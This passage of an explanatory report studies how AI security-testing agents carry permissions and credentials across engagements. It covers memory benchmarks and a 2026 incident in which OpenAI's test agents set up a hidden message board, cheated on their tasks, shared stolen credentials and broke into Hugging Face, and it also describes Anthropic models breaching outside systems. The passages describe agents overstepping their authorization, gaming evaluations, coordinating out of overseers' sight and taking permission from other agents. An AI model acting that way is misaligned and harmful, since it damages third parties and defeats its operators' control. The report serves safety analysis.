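Seven models served as writers and two as executors. The writers kept their memories either as free text or as "typed" records, which have fixed fields for details such as the machine and the end date. In the one-shot setup, the writer read the whole history and wrote the memory once. In the incremental setup, it saw only its current memory and the next batch of messages, and updated the memory each time. An agent that works for one client after another would normally have to update its memory incrementally.

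Before the main experiment, the researchers gave both executors accurate memories generated directly from the ledger. The executors carried out every authorized request and none of the unauthorized ones.

### From a false permission to an unauthorized action

The false-authority rate is the share of unauthorized requests that the memory wrongly shows as permitted. Let *F* mean that the memory contains false authority for a request, and *G* that the executor carries the request out. The chance that an unauthorized request succeeds is then

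P(*G*) = P(*F*) × P(*G* | *F*) + P(not *F*) × P(*G* | not *F*)

where P(*F*) is the false-authority rate and P(*G* | *F*) is the chance that the executor acts on a false permission.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 unauthorized requests and its memory wrongly shows permission for 200 of them, a false-authority rate of 20 percent. If the executor acts on 99 percent of those 200, it carries out 198. If it also carries out 1 percent of the other 800 through its own mistakes, the total rises by 8 to 206. Halving the false-authority rate would prevent 98 of these actions, compared with 4 from halving the executor's own mistakes.

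The real results look much like this. Cerruti and colleagues measured false authority only in typed memory, because a program can check the fields in that memory against the ledger. The table shows the results for typed memory with incremental updates.

| Domain | False-authority rate | Trials in which the executor acted on a false permission | Unauthorized requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
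| Procurement | 25.9% | 124 of 126 | 26.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 10.5% | 120 of 120 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 45.4% | 142 of 144 | 45.9% |

Across the three domains, the executors acted on false permissions in 99.0 percent of trials. When the researchers replaced each faulty memory with an exact one and repeated the requests, the executors carried out only 1 of 390. Only the memory had changed, which is strong evidence that it caused the unauthorized actions. Switching executors changed the rates by less than one percentage point in each domain. An executor that obeys the permissions it sees cannot detect that one of them is false.

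### One-shot and incremental memory

Incrementally updating the memory caused most of the harm. The table gives the percentage of unauthorized requests that the executors carried out with each kind of memory.

| Domain | Text, one-shot | Text, incremental | Typed, one-shot | Typed, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 0.7 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 10.5 |
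| Finance | 2.5 | 22.0 | 0.3 | 45.9 |

Cybersecurity was the safest domain for most writers, but with typed memory, incremental updating still raised its rate of unauthorized actions from 0.6 to 10.5 percent. It also reduced the share of authorized requests that the executors carried out, from 94.9 to 88.4 percent. Writers differed widely. In one of three repetitions of the typed, incremental cybersecurity test, three of the seven writers caused no unauthorized actions, while Qwen-Plus, a model from Alibaba, caused them for 31 percent of unauthorized requests.

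Of 7,770 saved versions of typed memory, 57 percent misrepresented the permissions, but only 7 percent gave the agent a permission it should not have had. The other errors removed a permission or concerned one that was no longer active.

When the executors received the raw cybersecurity history, they carried out 34 percent of unauthorized requests, more than with any kind of memory, so giving the agent the whole record instead of a memory is not a reliable alternative.

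### Why false permissions formed

In procurement and finance, writers' errors mostly came from misreading messages. Someone without authority to grant permission would repeat an old limit, and the writer would change the record to match. In one procurement case, the agent was allowed to buy up to $9,500 of computing and storage credits, but the memory listed a limit of $18,000 and added managed support. The entry cited a colleague's note and two automatic messages about a data migration that had imported the old figure, none of which was an approval. The executor then placed two orders that the real permission did not cover.

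To isolate the effect of repetition, Cerruti and colleagues generated procurement histories that differed only in how often later messages repeated an outdated permission. The false-authority rate was 0.5 percent with no repetitions, 17.5 percent with two and 13.4 percent with four.

This mistake is presumably easier to make if the memory keeps a statement but drops who made it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes a benchmark for this problem that uses pairs of stored notes, one with the source and one without. The benchmark counts a user's own statement as authorization, but not a statement by the assistant or a tool. Keeping the source is not enough, though, because EAL-Bench's writers had to cite the messages behind each typed permission and still misread them.

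Writers also misread records of the agent's own actions. In each of three rounds, the researchers added a log line to the history after each request and had the writer update its memory. Writers created 171 permissions that cited only these lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. In one case, the executor had correctly referred an unauthorized $5,700 coffee order to a person for approval, and the writer took the log of that referral as permission for the order. A writer could misread a testing agent's log of a successful login in the same way. However, the log lines reduced legitimate work more than they increased unauthorized actions. After three rounds, the executors carried out 14.3 percentage points fewer authorized requests than in the comparison runs, and 2.7 points more unauthorized ones.

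In cybersecurity, rejected memory updates accounted for 503 of the 529 failures that the researchers traced. Late in each history, the duty officer sends a signed message that replaces the entire list of permissions. The writer has to turn it into an edit that fits the memory's format and size limit. If the software rejects two attempts, it keeps the previous memory, so permissions that the officer has just withdrawn stay active. The result depends partly on what the software does after a rejection. If it suspended all permissions until an update succeeded, the same failure would block legitimate work instead.

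### What the remedies did

The researchers tried several changes to typed, incremental memory. The table shows the percentage of requests that the executors carried out after each one.

| Change | Unauthorized, all domains | Authorized, all domains | Unauthorized, cybersecurity | Authorized, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 93.1 | 10.5 | 88.4 |
| Source filter | 7.3 | 53.2 | 10.5 | 88.4 |
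| Log of permission changes | 9.3 | 68.6 | 11.6 | 77.5 |
| Separate field for notes | 14.5 | 91.4 | 14.0 | 84.8 |
| Rebuild every three batches | 4.9 | 95.2 | 6.6 | 92.7 |
| Written instruction | 15.0 | 89.1 | 20.4 | 78.7 |

The source filter deletes any permission that cites a message from someone who cannot grant it. It also deletes valid permissions that cite a colleague, which is why so many authorized requests failed. It had no effect in cybersecurity, where the false permissions cited the right person but were out of date.

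With the log of permission changes, the writer records only what changed, and a program works out the current permissions. Writers often missed a change. A missed grant blocked legitimate work, and a missed withdrawal left an old permission active.

The separate field let writers record informal or pending changes outside the permission records. It improved results in procurement and finance but made them slightly worse in cybersecurity.

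Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three batches was the only change in the table that reduced unauthorized actions in all three domains, but it required the writers to read 1.2 to 3 times as much text. In a small procurement test, the executors carried out 2.5 percent of unauthorized requests when the rebuild came after the last messages, but 48.1 percent when two more updates followed it. An operator could rebuild the memory just before each new engagement, but only if it had kept the full record of earlier ones, which may conflict with its duty to delete clients' data.

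The written instruction required writers to record only permissions that an authorized approver had granted, whatever anyone else said. Where misreading was the problem, it cut unauthorized actions from 26.6 to 8.5 percent in procurement and from 45.9 to 11.8 percent in finance. In cybersecurity, it nearly doubled them, from 10.5 to 20.4 percent, and six of the seven writers did worse. The software rejected more of their updates when the duty officer replaced the list. In one case, the writer correctly planned to withdraw permission for one machine and grant it for another, but it first tried to remove an entry that did not exist, and its second edit was too long. The old permission remained, and the executor installed a patch on a machine it no longer had permission to touch.

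Cerruti and colleagues do not know why the instruction led to more bad edits. The memory's size limit was only part of the problem. In a test with four of the writers, doubling that limit reduced unauthorized actions in cybersecurity from 12.5 to 1.6 percent without the instruction, but only from 14.5 to 8.2 percent with it. The remaining rejected edits had formatting errors.

More computation reduced unauthorized actions slightly. They fell from 11.3 to 8.5 percent when each writer produced eight candidate memories for a procurement case and chose one. An exact memory was among the eight in 54 percent of cases, but the writers picked it in only 24 percent.

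These figures don't measure how often real testing agents fail. The histories are constructed, with one clearly identified authority and more orderly messages than in most workplaces. The actions never affect an outside system, and no task involves breaking into a network or reusing a client's password. None of the seven writer models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the rates may also differ for those companies' models. The repair experiment supports the more general conclusion that executors will act on false memories even if they make no mistakes with accurate ones.

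### When the memory knows that a permission has ended

EAL-Bench's executors always receive the complete memory, but many real agents search a larger store and see only the closest matches. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested what such searches return. They loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy that allowed something harmful and a current policy that forbade it, then asked an ordinary question and let an agent act on the results.

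Two of the systems returned both policies with the revoked one ranked first, though one did so only after the researchers switched off its default filter. Agents using these two systems took the harmful action in 43.1 percent of 1,620 trials. Both systems had marked the old policy as revoked, but the agent received only the text of the policies. Telling the agent to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2 percent, because the agent could not identify which were outdated. Removing revoked records from the search results reduced the rate to zero.

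That filter works only if the system has marked the record. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policy change as ordinary text, three of the five systems never recorded that the old policy had ended. An early version of the researchers' filter guessed the age of policies from their order in the search results. On a system that provided no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0 to 100 percent.

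Even a correct list of current permissions may not show which ones will remain after the next withdrawal. Suppose a client hires a contractor, who approves an agent's access to the client's network. The list is the same whether or not the client also approved the agent directly. If the client then dismisses the contractor, the agent keeps its permission only if the client had also approved it directly.

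Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove that the number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Imagine that permission passes down a chain from the client through *N* people or agents, each approving the next. Anyone in the chain might also have approved someone further down directly. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible extra approvals of this kind, and none of them changes who has access now. Each can matter after a withdrawal, so at least

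2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

different histories produce the same current permissions but can require different decisions later. For a chain of five, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 histories.

Choi and colleagues also tested four open-weight models on 16 pairs of cases that looked the same before a withdrawal but had opposite answers afterwards. With only a short extract of the history, the models got both answers right for at most 2 pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right.

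### An agent that remembers "access to this network approved"

Suppose that by May the agent's memory of the retailer's test has shrunk to one line, "access to this network approved". Summarizing may have removed the end date. The line could also have come from a colleague's remark or the agent's own log of a successful login, or it could have remained because an update failed after the retailer ended the test early. The retailer did once approve access, but the line is now false authority because it reads as a current permission.

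The agent is now working for the hospital, and the retailer's backup server turns up again, perhaps because the hospital and the retailer use the same supplier. If the note in its memory is all the agent can see about the server, EAL-Bench suggests it will probably log in. The hospital's rules of engagement should prevent this, since they list only the hospital's systems. In Shen and colleagues' tests, agents took the harmful action in 81.0 percent of trials without an explicit rule against it and in 12.9 percent with one, though the scenarios also differed in other ways. A clear scope in the agent's instructions would therefore probably help, but it might not always override the note.

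An end date in the note would also help. With accurate memories, EAL-Bench's executors refused every request outside the permitted time. The date would not help if the retailer had stopped the test on March 20 and the agent's memory still listed March 31 as the end date. A formal check on data isolation would also miss the mistake if its list of permissions came from the agent's own notes.

To get in, the agent also needs a credential that still works. Suppose that an operator's agents come across former clients' systems 500 times in a year when they have no permission to enter. If their memories wrongly show permission in 10 percent of these cases, the agents act on 99 percent of those, and half of the old passwords still work, the expected number of intrusions is

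500 × 0.10 × 0.99 × 0.50 ≈ 25

There would be about as many failed logins, which are also unauthorized uses of a client's password. Clients can reduce intrusions by changing their passwords, and credentials that expire automatically would do the same. But only the operator can correct the agent's notes. If the operator's software has also saved an approval for logging in to servers, the agent will log in before anyone sees the request.

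## Credentials passed between test runs in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left notes, passwords and keys for one another on a server they could all reach. Nobody had designed the server to serve as the agents' memory or authorized any of the tests to access Hugging Face.

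Most of the public evidence comes from two accounts published on August 26. OpenAI released a technical report with a timeline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

### The first notes

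The break-in began during runs of ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a specified weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally. Many runs shared one login for this service, which did not hide one run's activity from another.

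Agents wrote their first file to the package server on April 20. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a message there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find notes like this one, and the server gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents the login, so they could use the server without breaking in.

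According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), such channels often began when one agent left a note or file as external memory. Other agents came across it and realized they could use the same place to collaborate.

By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the board and the internet access. From June 26, agents also had administrator access to the package server, and they used the board to share commands, results and credentials. A security alert on June 27 led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

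### The clean-up of July 5 and 6

The agents' activity overloaded the package server on July 4. The next day, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6, OpenAI had brought a rebuilt server online, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator access.

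Rebuilding the compromised server erased the board, where agents had kept information, as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not yet know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

The clean-up removed what the agents had written, but agents could still write to the new server in a way that others could read. The clean-up also did nothing about the models that had learned to use the old server. In *What Happened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "utterly insane" that OpenAI let those models continue training.

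### A new board within a day

OpenAI restarted its security tests on July 7. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were writing messages to one another again at 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later.

Another agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, started the main board later that evening after deciding that its own task was impossible. METR's reading of its transcript suggests that the agent came up with the idea independently. It did not know about the board that others had started earlier that day, and it took about seven hours to get from noticing that it could write to the server to asking for help there. Fortune (2026), however, describes the agents as persistent and says they "spun up a new version" of the board, which might suggest that they remembered the old one.

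Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a new agent started on the same task with a larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent then skipped one piece of source code because its "predecessor" had already examined it.

Individual agents also used the board as a memory. Some of the virtual computers reset during the tests, which returned the agents on them to an earlier state but left their messages on the board. Some agents apparently backed up their notes there so that they would still have them after a reset. One agent found messages it had written but could not remember sending.

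### How much the investigators could see

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. They estimate that this material covers slightly more than 90 percent of the activity on the board in that period. OpenAI could redact nonpublic information, though METR says the report notes everything important that was removed.

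The investigators could not read that much text, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR does not believe the agents deceived the team but has no way to confirm it.

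OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the May notes and the events of July 19. METR saw only one transcript from before the clean-up. Almost all the evidence for what passed between runs over longer periods therefore comes from OpenAI.

### Credentials on the board

Agents sought access to Hugging Face to find out how ExploitGym scored their answers. Many had already obtained the answer to their own task by cheating, but believed that a scorer would check their method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check methods, so the effort did not improve their scores.

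On July 10, an agent found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that they worked and posted them to the board. According to OpenAI, this made them available to agents "in subsequent evaluations". METR reports two working credentials from the same discovery. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither organization explains the difference.

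Early on July 11, the same agent got Hugging Face's systems to disclose credentials for its production environment, the live systems that serve its users. Agents put these on the board too. Three later uses show how far one agent's discovery could travel:

- A separate run used a production credential from the board to obtain another pair of credentials, for cloud storage. It then reported on the board that the new pair worked and what storage it opened.
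- An agent running GPT-5.6 took a production credential from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. Most of the other agents in the attack ran a different model, an internal research prototype.
- Another run read four files of results that agents had uploaded to a public dataset from Hugging Face's machines. It never entered those machines itself.

In the first case, a stored credential led to a new one, and information about the new one was added to the store. The third run needed no credential for Hugging Face's production systems because earlier intruders had made their results public.

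Agents also kept credentials outside the board. By July 9, they had an exposed login for a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They kept files in that account until July 13, including more credentials. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four services. Agents used one for storage and another to relay traffic, and only read information from the other two. Wiping the package server would not have removed anything from these accounts.

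In total, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Several agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working, and one posted to the board that a token was now invalid.

### What a different model found on July 19

Agents had also gone back to attacking OpenAI's own package server. On July 13, they stole its signing key and gave themselves administrator access.

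Six days later, OpenAI was running a separate evaluation of another internal model. This model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next planned model, Astra, but had different later-stage training. The agents in this evaluation found key material and code for making administrator tokens on the package server. Earlier agents had left these files in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read without a login. The new agents used them to create a working administrator token.

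With the stolen signing key, the new agents could make credentials whenever they needed them, without repeating the earlier theft or finding a hidden account left open. Deleting old tokens therefore would not have kept them out. Only changing the key would have, and OpenAI did not yet know that anyone had stolen it.

An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests. On July 20, its responders found that files in the Organization 1 account contained the Hugging Face credentials that the agents had passed between runs. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after discovering the intrusion, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same event.

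### Permission from other agents

Some agents treated the board as a source of permission. In METR's paraphrase, one agent with newly acquired cloud credentials reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to because nobody on the board had told it to hold off. OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because its task did not authorize harm to real outside systems. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Neither the lack of objections nor the "GO" message gave the agents permission, because no one on the board could authorize an attack on Hugging Face.

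The agents' habit of consulting the board occasionally restrained them. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account to ask for access. It asked the board, but not OpenAI, for consent and dropped the idea when another agent refused.

Many agents joined the attack without falsely believing they had permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that agents often recognized that the attack was out of scope, yet more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined it. In EAL-Bench, described earlier, agents with an accurate record of their permissions almost never exceeded them. That result may not hold for highly persistent agents with impossible tasks, so accurate memory alone would probably not have prevented the attack.

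### Which steps were carryover

Under this reference's definitions, it is natural to treat each run as a separate engagement, because OpenAI gave an agent one task against one target and the authorization ended with the run. OpenAI was both the operator and the client.

The board fits the definition of persistent memory because its contents outlived individual runs and other agents could load them into their contexts, although OpenAI never intended it for that purpose. The agents also clearly lacked authorization. OpenAI had not tried to authorize attacks on Hugging Face, and could not have done so without that company's consent. It controlled both the package server and its signing key, so it could have authorized agents to use the key, but it had not.

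The case shows that agents will use credentials that other agents left for them. It provides little evidence about whether agents notice that an old authorization has expired, because the agents involved never had permission to use the Hugging Face credentials, unlike the agent in the retailer's test, whose permission had expired.

Timing is the hardest part of the definition to check, because carryover requires an earlier engagement and many of these runs overlapped. Two agents that exchange a password while both are working are sharing it, which can be just as harmful but does not require anything to be kept after an engagement ends.

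| Step | What another agent used | Timing | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access in May | Information from the first board | Two weeks after the first note; unclear which runs had ended | Possibly carryover |
| Handover on July 9 | A file of research notes | Both runs still active | Sharing |
| User credentials from July 10 | Logins for Hugging Face | The finder was still active on July 11, but new runs kept joining | Sharing at first, possibly carryover later |
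| Production credentials from July 11 | Access to protected data and cloud storage | Separate runs; no public evidence that the first had ended | At least sharing |
| Information about the scorer on July 11 | Part of the command that started it | The first agent had already submitted its answer | Carryover of target knowledge |
| Signing key on July 19 | Key material and code | Six days later, by a different model | Carryover of a credential |

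Agents also shared information about the scorer, which has received less attention than the stolen passwords. An agent normally stops when it submits an answer, so it cannot tell others what happens next. One agent arranged for a message to reach the board after its submission that revealed part of the command that ran the scorer. Later agents used this to plan more precise experiments. The first run was over by then, and the information concerned a particular system that OpenAI had not asked anyone to investigate.

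Some of these entries would change if an engagement were defined more broadly, as OpenAI's whole evaluation of one model. Most of the exchanges between July 8 and July 13 would then fall within a single engagement and count as scope creep by many agents at once. The events of July 19 would still count as carryover because they involved a separate evaluation of a different model.

*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes the events as three AI civilizations, each arising from the ashes of the one before. This description fits the third group best, because it found and used the second group's keys. The second group started with an empty server, so anything it inherited from the first must have come another way.

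### What passed through training

The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while the first board existed, which OpenAI believes mattered. In rare cases during training, agents improvised ways to communicate, and the training rewarded some of this behavior. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed fairly flat, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI concludes that this probably made the idea of using the package server as a board more obvious.

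That would be carryover of a habit, which is closer to general technique than to target knowledge. There is no public evidence that the model's weights retained a password or the text of a note, and the agents' behavior suggests that the weights did not. Agents had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens on May 26, but in July their successors searched for Hugging Face credentials again, and the one that succeeded called it a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH".

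It is also unclear how much the habit contributed. Agents had the same reasons as before to look for help, and they could still ask for it on the rebuilt server. A clean comparison would run a version of the model from before the first board on the same tasks, with an equally empty server. Outside researchers could not do this because OpenAI had restricted access to the model, and METR could not query it.

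OpenAI's second clean-up did include the models. On July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

Mowshowitz doubts that this settles the matter. OpenAI had also paused Astra's training for two weeks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that either the problem extends beyond models exposed to the board, or OpenAI did not return its other models to earlier versions. Both could be true. The behavior could also have a common cause elsewhere in the training, such as impossible tasks.

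### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals.

Its figures support the first part of this explanation. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Allowing for the sizes of the two groups, unsolved tasks came up

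(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as often as the others. Agents that could finish their jobs had little reason to go looking for a board.

The agents also lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' agents. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its scope during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could cut that rate to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested.

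These results suggest that the same attack would be much less likely in an ordinary product. They are less reassuring about carryover, because agents that share a store can all use what one break-in obtains. For example, if safeguards cut the share of runs that break into something from 20 percent to 0.2 percent, 10,000 runs would still produce 20 break-ins, and a single one could put a working key where thousands of later runs might find it. OpenAI did not report how often its protected agents use a credential left by another agent, so the size of this risk is unknown.

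### How rare the case was

"Rare" is hard to accept as a description of the notes themselves, because agents had been leaving them since at least May, and several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models generally tended to set up improvised boards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that another group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026 and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

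The description fits the attack on Hugging Face better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still calls it the most severe activity of its kind the company has found. But in July, OpenAI had disclosed that models used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts during other evaluations. It therefore seems fairly common for these models to leave and find material, while a break-in on this scale has been exceptional so far.

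Critics disagree with OpenAI about the cause as well as the frequency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, says the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly "prosaic" and complains that its report includes almost none of the models' reasoning. Cotra told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. OpenAI has moved some way toward this view. It now says it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later understood that models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

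In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also object to calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that these words distract investigators from how the company designed its systems and what its managers decided. The investigators include a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

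The record partly supports this criticism as it applies to carryover. OpenAI gave many runs the same login to one server. Some of its staff knew about the board in May and June, and the company restarted its tests three days after the outage without understanding what the agents had been using the server for. The incident required both a security failure and agents willing to use a stolen key, and correcting either would have made the July 19 carryover harder.

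### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. This explanation does not involve memory.

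A single run with no access to earlier ones could fail like this, so the four cases look more like agents exceeding the scope of their current job. Anthropic's explanation does not rule out that some of the agents also used material from earlier runs, but it gives no reason to classify the cases as carryover. One of the models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A later run could find such a package until someone removes it, as agents at OpenAI found files that other agents had left in public datasets.

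METR notes that improvised boards have also appeared in incidents with agents from companies other than OpenAI, and links to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behavior during the institute's own security tests. That report covers a separate case from Anthropic's four.

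## How carryover can be measured

In the Hugging Face case, the public record often doesn't show whether one run had ended before another used what the first left behind. A planned experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide what the agent sees in the first engagement, when that engagement ends and what the agent remembers of it.

No published experiment appears to have run an attack agent on engagements for two clients and counted how often it used the first client's credentials in the second engagement. The nearest measurements come from research on privacy, data tracking and sandboxes.

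### Why clearing the memory hides carryover

Most benchmarks reset the agent between tasks. If it remembered earlier tasks, its score would depend on their order, and agents would be difficult to compare. But a reset also empties the memory store, so the carryover rate is always zero, even for an agent that would reuse an old password if it could retrieve one.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) concludes that such benchmarks miss leaks between sessions "by construction". They may grade each task correctly and still fail to detect a credential carried from one task to the next, as in Siu and colleagues' example.

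Measuring carryover requires more than leaving the agent's memory on between tasks. If every task has its own network and passwords, an agent may store hundreds of credentials and never find a system in a later task that accepts one. At least one credential or fact about the target from the first task has to be useful in the second, and the grader has to know where each item came from.

### Remembered facts in the wrong setting

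*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models share remembered personal facts only when appropriate. It used 10 fictional people with an average of 147 facts each, covering matters such as health, money and legal trouble. For each person, a model had to write roughly 46 messages, for example to a landlord or a loan officer, with all of that person's facts in its context.

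The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each fact belonged in each message from the viewpoint of three types of people, from very private to unconcerned. They scored only the pairings on which all three agreed. On average, a message had to include about 7 of the facts and leave out about 84.

The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in the wrong message, with five attempts at each message. It includes only facts that the model should sometimes withhold. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model included.

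| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In one case, a model negotiating a lease told the landlord that the tenant's nursing license had been suspended. Models often picked the right subject but the wrong details. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82 percent of the necessary financial facts and 14 percent of the ones it should have withheld. Prompts that stressed privacy reduced violations but also made GPT-5 leave out more of what the recipient needed.

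The violations also accumulated. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1 percent of the facts wrongly after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. Repeating each prompt five times raised the figure to 25.1 percent, because the model leaked different facts each time. If a fact has a chance *p* of leaking in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it leaks at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

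If an agent has a client's password in memory and a 1 percent chance of misusing it in each later engagement, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 engagements is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. A test of only one later engagement would greatly understate this risk.

*CIMemories* leaves out most of what a testing agent does. The models it tested had no tools and wrote one message at a time. They also received every fact automatically, so the benchmark does not measure whether an agent would have stored or retrieved a fact.

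### Facts scattered over several sessions

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases that includes storage and retrieval. Each case spreads the pieces of a secret over four or five sessions. In one case, the first session explains that a code name refers to a repayment schedule for overdue rent at a neighborhood center. Other sessions connect the code name to the user's next payment and give the date. No single session reveals the secret, but together they show that the user is behind on rent. The agent then gets an ordinary task that does not require mentioning the secret.

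A similar problem could arise in penetration testing. An agent might record at one client how a supplier names its accounts, and at another which customers the supplier has. Neither note contains a password, so a scan of the memory for secrets would find nothing, but the agent could combine them to work out which account to look for at a third company.

Six memory systems processed the sessions in order, and each later supplied up to five stored items to the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Yang and colleagues checked separately whether each system had stored the key facts, whether it supplied them to the model, and whether the model stated the whole secret. They counted a case as disclosed if the model stated the whole secret in at least two of three trials.

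| Input | Trials with all key facts in the store | Trials in which they all reached the model | Cases disclosed | Answers disclosing the secret when all key facts reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 100.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| MemGPT | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 10.8% |
| Mem0 | 99.7% | 64.8% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| SimpleMem | 100.0% | 81.5% | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| MemoryBank | 99.8% | 98.4% | 8.7% | 10.8% |
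| LangMem | 60.2% | 60.2% | 5.9% | 13.8% |
| Full history, no memory system | – | 100.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| No history | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

LangMem led to fewer than half as many disclosures as A-Mem, largely because it lost information. When all the key facts reached the model, it disclosed the secret almost equally often with either system. A version of LangMem that retained more could therefore lose this advantage. The control without any history confirms that the model was not guessing the secrets.

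Disclosure also depended on the connections between notes. In 207 pairs of cases, the researchers replaced the names and identifiers that linked one record to another but left the key facts visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4 to 7.7 percent with A-Mem and from 15.0 to 1.9 percent with MemGPT. For a testing agent, the name of a shared supplier could be such a link.

With retrieved memories, Qwen3.5-9B completed at most 20 percent of the tasks, whichever memory system it used. Yang and colleagues also tested other models with up to 31 billion parameters and found some disclosure with every memory system, at rates from 0.7 to 20.1 percent. All of these models are far weaker than the strongest available in 2026, and stating a secret in a message is different from using a password.

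### Tracing an action to an earlier item

If an agent logs in to a server with a password that appears in its notes, that alone doesn't prove it took the password from there. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that addresses this kind of question by analyzing an agent's logs after a run. Its main purpose is to find out whether hostile material, such as a malicious web page, influenced an agent's later actions.

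When material enters from a listed source, NeuroTaint attaches a label. If the agent saves the material, the label goes into the memory with it, and it comes back when the agent retrieves the entry days later. When the agent then does something consequential, such as sending an email or running code, NeuroTaint compares that action with all the labeled material that could have reached it:

1. It looks for a unique random marker that it added to the material on arrival.
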